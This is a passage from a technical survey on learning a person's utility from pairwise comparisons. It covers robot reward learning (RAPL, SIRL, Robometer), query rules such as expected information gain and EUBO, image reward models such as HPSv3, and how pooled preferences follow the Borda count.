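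### Simulated tests of RAPL

Tian and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network trained to classify photographs. They replaced its final layer with one that outputs 32 numbers and trained only this new layer, which has about 16,400 weights. A simulated rater ranked 150 triplets of videos according to a known reward. For the final step, RAPL also used ten expert demonstrations.

The experiments compared RAPL with a direct reward model, which learned a reward for each image from the same 150 rankings. They also tested the optimal-transport reward with other encoders, which used no rankings. Every controller received the true positions of the robot and the objects, so differences in performance came from the reward and not from how well the controller perceived the scene.

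In two simple two-dimensional tasks, robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% and 60% of the time, similar to robots trained on the true reward. The direct model was fairly competitive on these tasks. In a more realistic simulation, an arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, close to the result of training on the true reward, while none of the other methods got much above 10%. On a harder version with extra objects in distracting colours, RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time and the others stayed near 10% or below.

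The next table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over the course of a video, averaged over 100 videos.

| Reward | Rankings used | Two objects | With distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward model | 150 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Masked autoencoder, tuned on images of the task | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
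| Photograph classifier | 0 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Tuning the masked autoencoder on images of the task helped only slightly. Tian and colleagues attribute this to its being trained to reconstruct images, though they didn't test this explanation directly.

RAPL also worked with fewer rankings, although its success rate fell from about 70% with 150 rankings to 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Doubling the direct model's rankings to 300 improved it, but it still performed far worse than RAPL. An image of what each network responded to suggested that the direct model responded to the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder responded mainly to the objects and the goal.

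### RAPL with a real person

The first study used no human answers. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real robot arm with three tasks: picking up a cup by its handle, picking up a bag of crisps by its edge, and placing a fork in a bowl without touching the tines or dropping it from too high. Collecting 200 human rankings for one task would have taken about a day, so they asked for 20. RAPL learned a reward from these and used it to produce 200 artificial rankings, on which they then trained the controller.

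The person graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share graded good.

| Task | Before training | 100 human rankings, used directly | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward model, 20 rankings | Direct reward model, 60 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

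RAPL averaged 0.67 across the tasks, while the direct model given the same 20 rankings averaged 0.27. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. RAPL also matched the 0.67 from 100 human rankings, which is the basis for the paper's claim that it needs five times less human data. Its advantage over the direct model given 60 rankings is less clear, because that model averaged 0.50 and the difference of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.10.

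### SIRL: similarity first, preference second

*Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning* (SIRL; Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two jobs more completely. People see three trajectories and say which two are most alike, without having to say which one they like. The idea is that two trajectories seem alike when they match on everything that matters, even if the robot's movements are quite different.

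If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, training minimises

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α) + max(0, d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α),

where d is the squared distance between embeddings and α is a margin. The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C, by at least the margin. SIRL then freezes the encoder and fits a utility to ordinary pairwise comparisons with Bradley-Terry.

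SIRL embeds each trajectory as a whole, so it avoids the problem of assigning credit to individual moments but also gives no reward for them. This is enough for a search that ranks complete trajectories, but less helpful for training a controller by trial and error.

In the harder of two simulated tests, each robot-arm trajectory was a list of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people cared about four features, such as the arm's distance from a laptop and whether it held a cup upright. SIRL predicted preferences no better than chance with 100 similarity answers, but with 1,000 it beat every alternative. The alternatives included a variational autoencoder, which did very badly, and encoders trained on 1,000 preference comparisons by other simulated people. A network with random weights was often a better starting point than those preference-trained encoders.

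Bobu and colleagues then collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten people and trained one shared encoder on all of them. Each person also answered 100 pairwise comparisons, 70 for fitting the utility and 30 for testing it. SIRL predicted the held-out answers better than a random encoder. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. Participants had trouble judging three-dimensional paths on a flat screen, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other when deciding what was similar. The researchers had also told them which two features mattered, which probably made the answers more uniform than they would be in practice.

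### Is feedback better spent on the embedding?

RAPL and SIRL both claim that a limited number of answers should be used to train the representation instead of the reward, but the results support a narrower version of this claim.

RAPL's advantage over the direct reward model is large, and it also appeared with a real person. But in the simulations, RAPL's reward also used ten expert demonstrations, which the direct model's reward didn't. The demonstrations can't fully explain the advantage, because the other encoders also used them and failed. Still, the comparison would have been fairer if the direct model had been trained on them too, for example by counting each demonstration as the winner against an ordinary attempt.

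SIRL used 1,000 similarity answers in addition to up to 190 comparisons for each new utility. Bobu and colleagues didn't test what would happen if the same person instead answered nearly 1,200 comparisons about the utility we want to learn. Only four features matter, so that might well be enough to learn the utility directly.

RAPL trains its encoder on preferences, but SIRL's experiments found that preference-trained encoders were poor. I think the results differ because RAPL uses its encoder for the same preferences that trained it, while SIRL reuses its encoder for people with other preferences. A preference-trained encoder is poorly suited to that reuse, like the cup embedding trained only on answers about tilt.

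The starting network also matters. Tian and colleagues say that learning a visual reward directly takes a prohibitive amount of feedback, which seems to be true when starting from a small photograph classifier. Torne and colleagues trained a reward directly, starting from a vision-language model, and 295 pairs were enough for a useful reward in the toast task. They had five judgements per pair, so the two cases aren't strictly comparable.

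For one person and one task, I would collect preferences rather than similarity judgements, and use RAPL's matching if good demonstrations are available. Similarity judgements make more sense when many later utilities will share an embedding.

### Reward models for robot video

Since 2025, many researchers have trained a single reward model on videos of many robots to try to avoid collecting new answers for every task. These models usually start from a vision-language model and take a video and a written instruction as input.

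In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. It learns to predict progress at every frame and which of two videos better completes the task. The program created the video pairs without human comparisons, by pairing successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of another task, and normal videos with partly rewound ones.

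The progress labels assign credit by elapsed time, so the label halfway through a successful video is 0.5, whatever the robot has achieved by then. The comparisons help to correct this, as the table's results for three versions of the model show. For each version, the table gives the correlation between its scores and elapsed time in successful videos, and Kendall's τ, which measures how well its final scores order failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The test videos came from scenes outside the training data. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model orders (1 + 0.64)/2 = 82% of pairs correctly.

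| Training | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Approximate pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 66% |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 77% |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 82% |

The correlation with time barely changes, although the last version is much better at telling good attempts from bad ones. A high correlation with time is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is good, even though papers often report it. RoboReward, an earlier model that grades videos from 1 to 5, had a τ of about 0.5, which corresponds to ordering about 75% of pairs correctly.

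Robometer also did better when it took both videos as input together (τ = 0.64) than when it scored them separately and compared the scores through Bradley-Terry (τ = 0.33). Comparing two videos jointly doesn't give either one a utility, so Robometer still uses predicted progress to score single videos.

These accuracies measure agreement with labels for how well an attempt went. Predicting which of two successful attempts a person prefers is a different and probably harder test. For example, a model can detect that the robot picked up the cup in both attempts but fail to predict that the person prefers the one where it used the handle.

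A broader test points to the same weakness in judging single moments. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones. But their moment-by-moment scores followed the time elapsed more closely than the state of the task, so a score could keep rising after the robot had undone its own work. No model gave a warning when the part of the scene that decided the outcome wasn't visible on camera. The survey also cites a real-robot study in which people rejected behaviour that had scored highly on learned rewards.

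Other methods keep the comparisons but have a vision-language model answer them. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) reports that these models often decline to answer when two images look too similar. It therefore asks only about pairs the model can probably tell apart, and starts the robot with a rough reward written by the model. The robots succeeded 89% of the time on average, 23 percentage points more than with the baselines. Success at standard tasks is a reasonable measure when everyone agrees on the goal, but it doesn't show that the model's answers match any particular person's taste.

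How much human feedback these models still need depends on their use. Robometer can judge whether a robot completed a familiar kind of task without any new human answers. Adapting it to a new collection of robot failures, with about 11,000 labelled trajectories, raised its τ from 0.44 to 0.80, or from about 72% to 90% of pairs ordered correctly. To learn personal preferences about how the robot does the task, the real-robot studies used between 20 rankings and a few hundred comparisons per task. It seems sensible to use a video model to discard failed attempts, so that the person only has to compare the successful ones.

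## Choosing which pairs to show

A program that shows random pairs wastes many of the person's answers. If the model can predict an answer with 99% confidence, the answer adds at most 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with up to one bit for an answer the model can't predict at all. Random pairs also contain mostly mediocre outputs. If we care about the best 1% of outputs, only one random pair in 10,000 will contain two of them.

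A query rule uses the answers so far to choose the next pair, and the right rule depends on the aim. We need accurate utility estimates for all outputs if we want to predict choices between any two of them, as Dew's clothing survey tried to do. If we only want to find the best output, the estimates need to be accurate only near the top of the person's ranking, and the model can misrank two outputs the person would never choose without harm.

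### Expected information gain

If we want an accurate utility everywhere, the natural choice is the pair whose answer should reduce our uncertainty about the utility function the most. Let q be the probability that the person picks A over B under one particular utility function. The posterior, for example from a Gaussian process, gives weight to many utility functions, so q has a distribution. Call its average p. The expected information gain is

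h(p) − average of h(q), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The function h measures, in bits, how unpredictable an answer is. Its maximum is one bit, when p is 1/2. The subtracted term is the unpredictability that would remain even if we knew the utility function exactly, because people's answers are noisy.

For example, suppose we are sure that the person finds A and B equally good. Then q is 1/2 under every plausible utility function, and the gain is zero. If q is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the gain is 0.53 bits, because the answer will make one of those two values of q more likely than the other.

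*Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* applied this rule to the ideal-point model in 2019. This was apparently the first search for a person's ideal point in an embedding to allow for wrong answers. The paper also proves a limit on how quickly any query rule can find that point. At best, the typical error halves with every d further answers, where d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. Massimino and Davenport's result implies that with random pairs and no wrong answers, halving the error takes twice as many answers in total. For a person who has already given 100 answers in a five-dimensional embedding, halving the error would take 100 more answers with random pairs, compared with 5 at the limit. Real searches will be slower than this limit because people give wrong answers and the program can't always construct the ideal pair.

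The paper tested the rule on a four-dimensional embedding of 10,000 foods, with simulated people who answered 80 questions each. Since 10,000 foods make about 50 million pairs, the program scored only a random sample of them. The paper also tested a second rule that needs much less computation. This rule favours pairs whose boundary passes close to the current estimate of the ideal point and whose foods differ in the direction where that estimate is least certain. Both rules located the ideal points substantially more accurately than random pairs did. Random pairs did better than two older methods that chose pairs adaptively but ignored noise when choosing them.

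### Expected utility of the best option

When the aim is to find the best output, Lin and colleagues suggest choosing the next question as if we had to give the person one output right after they answer. We would give them the output with the highest predicted utility, so the best question is the one that makes the expected utility of that output as high as possible.

Calculating this directly is slow, because for every possible pair we would have to find the new best output after each possible answer. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the answers contain no errors, we can instead pick the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO). This is the average of max(u(A), u(B)) over the posterior. If the posterior is normal, it equals

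b + (a − b) Φ((a − b)/s) + s φ((a − b)/s),

where a and b are the predicted mean utilities, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and φ is the standard normal density.

The proof uses the fact that any question has two possible answers, each of which leads us to recommend some output. If we instead ask the person to compare those two outputs, they get whichever they prefer, which is at least as good as what the original question would have led us to recommend. If the answers are noisy and we ask about the pair with the highest EUBO, the loss in utility is at most 0.43 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with asking the best question to a person who makes no errors.

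### An example with three pairs

Suppose the program can show one of three pairs. To calculate the information gain, assume a probit model in which the noise in the perceived difference has a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair | Mean utilities | Standard deviation of the difference | EUBO | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| C and D | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
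| E and F | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.26 |

For E and F, (a − b)/s is 0.5, so EUBO is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.691 + 1 × 0.352 = 1.20. The average probability that the person picks E is Φ(0.5/√2) = 0.64, so the unpredictability of the choice is 0.94 bits. Noise accounts for 0.68 bits of that, leaving a gain of 0.26 bits.

The information rule narrowly picks A and B, because the answer for that pair is the hardest to predict. EUBO picks E and F. To see why, suppose these six outputs are the only options and their utilities are unrelated across pairs. Without asking anything, we would recommend C or E, each with an expected utility of 1. If we ask about A and B, the winner's expected utility is only 0.40, so we would recommend C or E whichever wins. Asking about C and D gains almost nothing, since C will almost certainly win. Asking about E and F raises the expected utility of our recommendation by about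 0.20.

Simulations by Erarslan and colleagues show the same trade-off. They compared EUBO with a rule that picks the question expected to give the most information about the highest utility of any output. With its tie model switched off, this rule led to a utility that ordered random pairs more accurately than EUBO's on all seven test functions, by 4 to 15 percentage points. But EUBO's final recommendation was as good or better on six of the seven, though the differences were small. The two methods also fitted the Gaussian process differently, so the query rule may not explain the whole gap.

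### Alternating questions with simulator runs

Lin and colleagues built EUBO into a search that alternates between asking the person questions and running the simulator. The program first simulates 16 or 32 inputs and fits a Gaussian process that predicts outputs from inputs. The person then compares pairs of outputs, and the program fits a second Gaussian process to these comparisons to estimate the person's utility. Next, the program simulates a batch of new inputs, chosen for their expected improvement over the best output so far, averaged over the uncertainty in both models, and then asks the person for more comparisons.

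The person can compare hypothetical outputs as well as simulated ones, but asking about outputs that no input can produce is of little use. A car designer would presumably prefer a car that is both the lightest and the safest possible, but knowing this doesn't help if no such car exists. So for each question, the program draws one plausible function from its output model, treats the outputs of that function as achievable, and picks the pair among them with the highest EUBO. Choosing pairs from the full range of each output number tended to work worse, because the program explored too many impossible combinations.

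The main tests used four simulated problems, including vehicle safety, with three to nine numbers per output. A simulated person answered three sets of 25 questions and picked the worse output 10% of the time. Lin and colleagues took this error rate from pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, who spent 8 to 13 seconds on each comparison.

The two-model search consistently found better designs than a single model that predicts utility directly from the inputs. Only a search given the true utility did better than the two-model search. Giving the single model a query rule based on EUBO made little difference, so the query rule doesn't explain its worse results. However, the single model's questions were limited to outputs that the program had already simulated, so we can't tell how much of the two-model search's advantage came from modelling outputs and utility separately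 and how much from its wider choice of questions. An information rule that also used achievable outputs performed nearly as well as EUBO, which suggests that restricting the questions to achievable outputs matters at least as much as the choice between these two rules.

The two-model search also did about as well when the person answered all 75 questions after the first batch of simulations, while the single model did considerably worse. With separate models, a person could therefore answer questions for about 15 minutes and then leave the simulator to run.

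These outputs were short enough to use without an embedding, and the tests used only simulated answers. Feng and colleagues extend the approach to much larger outputs with a trained embedding.

### Reusing earlier outputs

Showing two new outputs for every question is wasteful if outputs are expensive to produce. Erarslan and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that produce one new output at a time and compare it with either the previous output or five earlier ones. The table shows what a budget of 100 units allows if each comparison costs 1 unit.

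| Approach | If an output costs 1 | If an output costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two new outputs per comparison | 66 outputs, 33 comparisons | 8 outputs, 4 comparisons |
| Each new output against the previous one | 50 outputs, 50 comparisons | 9 outputs, 9 comparisons |
| Each new output against five earlier ones | 16 outputs, 80 comparisons | 6 outputs, 30 comparisons |

The simulations all used EUBO. When producing outputs took almost no resources, comparing two new outputs at a time worked best, but comparing each new output with the previous one was nearly as good. When producing and judging took about the same resources, comparing with the previous output was consistently best. When production took most of the resources, comparing each new output with five earlier ones was clearly better.

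The machine for plant-based meat took 5 to 10 minutes to produce each sample, and the operators took about as long to judge it. They could compare it only with the previous sample, because older ones had gone cold.

Images and simulator results can be stored unchanged, so a program can pair a new one with any earlier output, such as the current favourite. Comparing each new output with an earlier one also links all the outputs, which avoids the problem of disconnected groups. Outputs then appear in many pairs, so the per-output noise term described earlier is worth adding.

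### Searching with many inputs

A query rule that searches the whole input space becomes inefficient with dozens of inputs. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* tests methods that stay near a promising design instead. The most robust method searches a box around the best design so far, enlarging it after a run of wins and shrinking it after a run of losses. Another compares the current design with random nearby ones, estimates the slope and curvature of the utility from the fitted Gaussian process, and moves toward higher estimated utility.

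On artificial functions with 8 to 96 inputs, the local methods were better when there were many inputs and the utility changed over short distances. On very smooth functions, they sometimes settled on a poor design near their starting point and did worse than global search.

The paper also reports experiments on tuning controllers for two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 parameters. Each search began from the best of a set of random controllers, five for every parameter. The box method ended with the best controllers on both robots, and the local methods generally tried fewer bad ones, which matters if a bad controller could damage a real robot. Without a promising start, the purely local methods were less reliable.

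These searches would be far too long for most people to complete. They used ten rounds per parameter, or 1,020 rounds for the larger robot, which would take a person nearly three hours at ten seconds per comparison. The comparisons came from noisy simulated scores, not people.

The methods in the paper learn utility directly from the inputs. Learning it from a short embedding of how the robot walks instead could reduce the number of questions. The program could learn how the 102 parameters affect the embedding from simulator runs, which need no human answers, and still use a local method to choose the next run.

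### Choosing from four images

Another way to get more from each question is to show more than two outputs. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* presents a method called MultiBO for people who have a particular image in mind but can't get any closer to it by rewording their prompt. In each of 50 rounds, the person sees four images and picks the closest, or several if they seem equally close. If they pick one, the probability that it is image i is

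e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃) + e^(u₄)),

where u₁ to u₄ are the utilities of the images. With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The program varies the images by stretching, rotating and bending features inside the image generator. It finds the settings with the highest expected improvement, then chooses four candidates that lie between these and the current best settings. It also adds random changes, mainly in the directions that affect the predicted utility most.

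After 50 rounds, the CLIP similarity between the final image and the target was 0.94 with four images per round and 0.81 with pairs. With four images, the person looked at twice as many images, and each choice can give two bits of information instead of one, so the result doesn't show that four images are better for the same effort. Six images were hardly better than four, and ten were worse. The paper suggests that people choose less reliably when they have too many options.

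Thirty volunteers then judged which final images were closest to the target. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%. The next best method, at 32%, was a version that replaced the human choices with a computed image distance, even though this distance was calculated from the target itself. This is good evidence that human choices can guide a search through images. But the volunteers judged only the final images, and the paper doesn't report how many people made the choices during the search. Matching a known target is also different from discovering what one likes, and people may answer less consistently without a target.

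### Real outputs or decoded ones

A query rule may call for an output that nobody has produced yet. If we have a decoder, we can generate that output from its point in the embedding, so the rule isn't limited to existing outputs. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* suggests generating new items this way for applications such as police sketches of faces or mixtures of ingredients. None of the studies in this section compares decoded outputs with real ones, so the case for using either rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

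Hypothetical outputs work well in Lin and colleagues' setting because each output is a short list of quantities. A person can judge an imagined car's mass and crash measurements as easily as a real car's. But a decoded image may be blurry or have strange edges, and the person may judge those faults instead of the design.

Decoded outputs also leave out any feature that the embedding has lost, such as the tilt of the cups, so the person's answers about decoded cups contain no information about tilt. Their choices between real cups do depend on it. The current model can't explain those choices, but we can store them and reuse them after adding tilt to the embedding.

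Query rules make the problem worse because they select outputs with high predicted utility or high uncertainty. These often lie outside the range of the decoder's training data, where decoded outputs are least reliable. If we use decoded outputs, we should decode only points close to the embeddings of real outputs, much as Lin and colleagues restrict their questions to achievable outputs.

Real outputs are the better default. A pool of 1,000 stored outputs gives 499,500 pairs, which should include some that are nearly as informative as any pair we could construct. If the program picks two points in the embedding, it can show the real outputs nearest to them. An image generator can make a new real output quickly, so it doesn't need a separate decoder. Decoded outputs make more sense when a simulation takes hours and the decoder has passed the earlier checks. Even then, the person should make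 the final choice from real outputs, as in Lin and colleagues' method.

### Asking for words instead of choices

A person who says "I don't care about the background, but the cup should lean more" has told us something that might take dozens of comparisons to learn. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn such messages into pairwise comparisons. After each batch of simulator runs, the language model generates questions for the person about their goals or particular results. It then uses all the person's messages to predict which output they would prefer in up to 64 pairs. *LILO* fits a Gaussian process to these predictions and uses it to choose the next batch.

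Asking the language model to compare pairs worked better than asking it to score each output directly, much as Shah and colleagues found with people. When the language model could label only a few pairs, choosing them with a version of EUBO led to better designs than choosing them at random, and the advantage grew as the number of labels fell from 32 to 8.

Across ten test settings, one message per round could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons. At the speed of the Meta pilot studies, that many comparisons would take one to three and a half minutes, so a message saves time if the person can write it faster than that. The advantage was largest at the start of the search. In later rounds, methods that used comparisons or exact utility scores caught up.

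These results probably overstate how much people's messages would help. The simulated person was another language model given a written description of the true utility, so it could explain exactly which qualities mattered and how much. We usually ask for comparisons because real people can't do this. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that studies with human decision-makers are still needed.

Words seem most useful early on, when the person can name what they want and the program has almost no data on their preferences. Comparisons are better for qualities that are hard to describe and for choosing between similar outputs late in the search. MultiBO, for instance, starts after rewording the prompt has stopped helping. A sensible session could begin with one or two written questions and then switch to pairs, with an optional comment box. If the person comments that all the cups look too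 upright, we can measure each cup's tilt and add it to the embedding.

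## Using other people's answers

One person may answer 50 questions about images, while public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of answers from other people. We can pool those answers into one utility for everyone, use them to learn an embedding and then fit each person's own utility on it, or start from the pooled utility and adjust it to the individual. The best choice depends on how much people's tastes differ.

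### One utility for everyone

Image reward models pool people's answers on the largest scale. They are trained on comparisons of two images made from the same prompt. They take an image and its prompt and return one number, which is used as the utility for every person.

These models start from a backbone, a network already trained on images and text. The backbone turns each image and prompt into an embedding, and a small added layer turns the embedding into a utility. Training adjusts both the added layer and the backbone to reduce the preference loss, so the answers shape the embedding as well as the utility. This is the "preference loss only" option described earlier, used with far more answers than one person can give.

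Two early examples, ImageReward and PickScore, appeared in 2023. ImageReward started from an image-text network called BLIP and used 137,000 comparisons by hired annotators. PickScore started from CLIP and used 584,000 comparisons by users. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) started from a larger model, a vision-language model with about 7 billion weights, and collected 1.17 million comparisons. For most of the pairs they collected themselves, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, and they trained only on the pairs with very high agreement.

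The larger backbone greatly improved accuracy. With the same training data, a CLIP backbone ordered 63.5% of the HPSv3 test pairs correctly, compared with 66.3% for a 2-billion-weight vision-language model and 76.9% for the 7-billion-weight model. But the 2-billion-weight model did worse than CLIP on the three older test sets, so a newer type of backbone doesn't guarantee better predictions.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from competing generators. Their reward model adds a linear layer to a backbone with 27 billion weights. To test the effect of more votes, they trained versions of the reward model on different numbers of votes and used each version to train an image generator. Another AI model then compared each new generator's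 images with the original generator's. The new generator won 54% of the time with 10,000 votes, 61% with 100,000, 61% with 500,000 and 64% with all of them. Most of the gain had come by 100,000 votes, although each figure comes from a single training run.

### Accuracy on old and new benchmarks

The table gives pairwise accuracy on the test pairs from each model's own project and on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a newer and harder benchmark.

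| Model | Comparisons in its dataset | ImageReward pairs | PickScore pairs | HPSv3 pairs | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 137,000 | 65.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 584,000 | 61.6% | 70.5% | 65.6% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million | 66.8% | 72.8% | 76.9% | 60.2% |

For comparison, CLIP without any preference training orders 60.8% of the PickScore pairs correctly.

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) built the text-to-image part of *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2) from 1,000 pairs of images by recent generators. They first discarded the easy pairs, on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine AI models agreed. Three professional annotators then judged each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner. Annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of the pairs that were left.

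This filtering makes MMRB2 a test of shared taste. It is likely to drop pairs that split the annotators evenly, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict one person's choices when tastes differ. Hu and colleagues also found that AI judges agreed with people less often when both outputs came from the same generator, with differences of up to 12%. A search usually compares outputs from one generator, so its pairs may be harder than the benchmark average.

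The most accurate models on MMRB2 reason in words before choosing. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write a list of weighted criteria for each prompt and score both images on each one. It reached 72.0% on MMRB2. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, reached 74.4% with no special training for the task. On GenAI-Bench, an older set of about 1,700 comparisons, the RubricRM model scored 74.1% and Gemini 73.9%, with HPSv3 close behind at 70.9%. *RationalRewards* (2026) likewise reports that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model beat all the open models that output only a score.

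RubricRM needed 31,835 human comparisons, far fewer than HPSv3. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example criteria and scores used to train RubricRM, so much of its ability came from a larger model. RubricRM also scores two images together, so an image's score can depend on which image it is paired with. To rank 1,000 images, a model like HPSv3 has to score each image only once, which makes it more convenient for a search, though it is less accurate than RubricRM.

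### What pooled answers can remove from the embedding

Training the backbone on preferences can remove information that most of the answers don't depend on. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* by showing models an image with one true caption and one false one. The captions differed in details like the number or position of objects. HPSv3 chose the true caption 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues describe as its backbone. On the ImageReward preference pairs, HPSv3 was about 10 points better.

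Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B as their backbone, so some of the 13-point loss may come from the difference between the two base models. But Su and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in a smaller model they trained themselves. Changing fewer of its weights helped only slightly, and averaging its weights with the original ones didn't help.

Their explanation is that the images in a preference pair often differ in both style and accuracy, so a model can predict the winner from style alone. To correct this, they added about 37,000 training pairs with one image and two captions. Suppose the utility is

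u(image, caption) = q(image) + m(image, caption),

where q measures how attractive the image is and m how well it fits the caption. When both captions go with the same image, q cancels out of the utility gap, and the model can reduce its loss only by improving m. The resulting model ordered 66.3% of the ImageReward pairs correctly, about as many as HPSv3, and did much better on the caption tests.

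A reward model's embedding needs the same checks as any other. For example, if one person judges cups by their tilt but most of the crowd ignored it, preference training may have made the backbone represent tilt less well.

### Pooled utilities follow the Borda count

A pooled utility must also combine the answers of people who disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data, such as who answered, what instructions they had, or what day it was.

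A Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that it wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a utility model flexible enough to give each output any value.

This is because, at the best fit, each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, as in the earlier example of a preference cycle. If A has a higher fitted utility than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every third output and beats B more often than not. A's predicted win rate is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual win rate.

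For example, suppose an image generator can draw a map in three colour schemes. Nine in ten people slightly prefer red and green to blue and orange. The other one in ten are colour-blind and can't read the red-green map. Everyone answers without errors.

| Map | Utility for nine in ten | Utility for one in ten | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
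| Blue-orange | 2 | 20 | 3.8 | 0.55 |
| Grey | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The blue-orange map has the highest average utility, but the fitted utility ranks the red-green map first. Raising the colour-blind group's utility for the blue-orange map from 20 to 2,000 would not change the fitted utility, because their answers would be the same.

The Borda count also depends on which other outputs are in the pool. If we add eight more grey maps that everyone values about as much as the first, the blue-orange map's count rises to 0.91 while the red-green map's stays at 0.90. The fitted ranking of these two maps reverses, although nobody's opinion of either has changed.

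Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example about a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but hurts low-income students a lot.

A utility fitted to pooled comparisons ranks outputs by their average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across outputs and, apart from some unusual cases, have the same distribution for each output. The maps don't meet this condition because people disagree far more about some maps than others. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

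Average utility isn't always the right target either, since a few people with extreme preferences can dominate it. Both averages can also be wrong when the search is on behalf of one person. For example, a colour-blind user needs a map they can read, whatever other people prefer on average.

### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a distribution of utilities to each output instead of a single number. In the simpler version, output A has a mean μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and the model predicts

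P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)).

This is the probit model with a separate amount of noise for each output. In the original example with three maps, the red-green map beats each of the others 90% of the time, but the blue-orange map always beats the grey one. To fit all three results, the model has to give the red-green map a very wide distribution and the other two narrow ones. The wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree about the red-green map. If we rank the maps by a low percentile of their distributions, such as the 1st, the blue-orange map comes first.

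The method also gives a summary of how much hidden context there is:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the σ²).

An r² near 1 means the outputs themselves explain nearly all the variation in utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone, and 0.53 when they combined the two without recording which was which.

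They also tried prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful responses. An ordinary utility fitted to the combined answers scored the harmful response above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their utility distributions reduced this to 13% with a more flexible distribution and 20% with a normal one. Accuracy at predicting which response people found more helpful fell from 68% to 66%.

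A wide distribution can come from each person's own uncertainty as well as from disagreement between people. If everyone were unsure about the red-green map and chose it 90% of the time, the pooled data would look the same as if people disagreed. HPSv3 uses a closely related model, with a mean and a spread for each image, to allow for annotators' uncertainty and errors. This raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 76.9% on its own test pairs and from 70.6% to 72.8% on the PickScore pairs.

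To separate disagreement from inconsistency, we need to know which answers came from the same person. Storing an anonymous identifier with each answer takes almost no effort, and it makes the remaining methods in this section possible.

### One metric, many ideal points

People who like different things may still pay attention to the same features. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, turn this idea into a model in which each person has their own ideal point but everyone measures distance in the same way. Person k's utility is

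u_k(z) = −(z − p_k)ᵀM(z − p_k),

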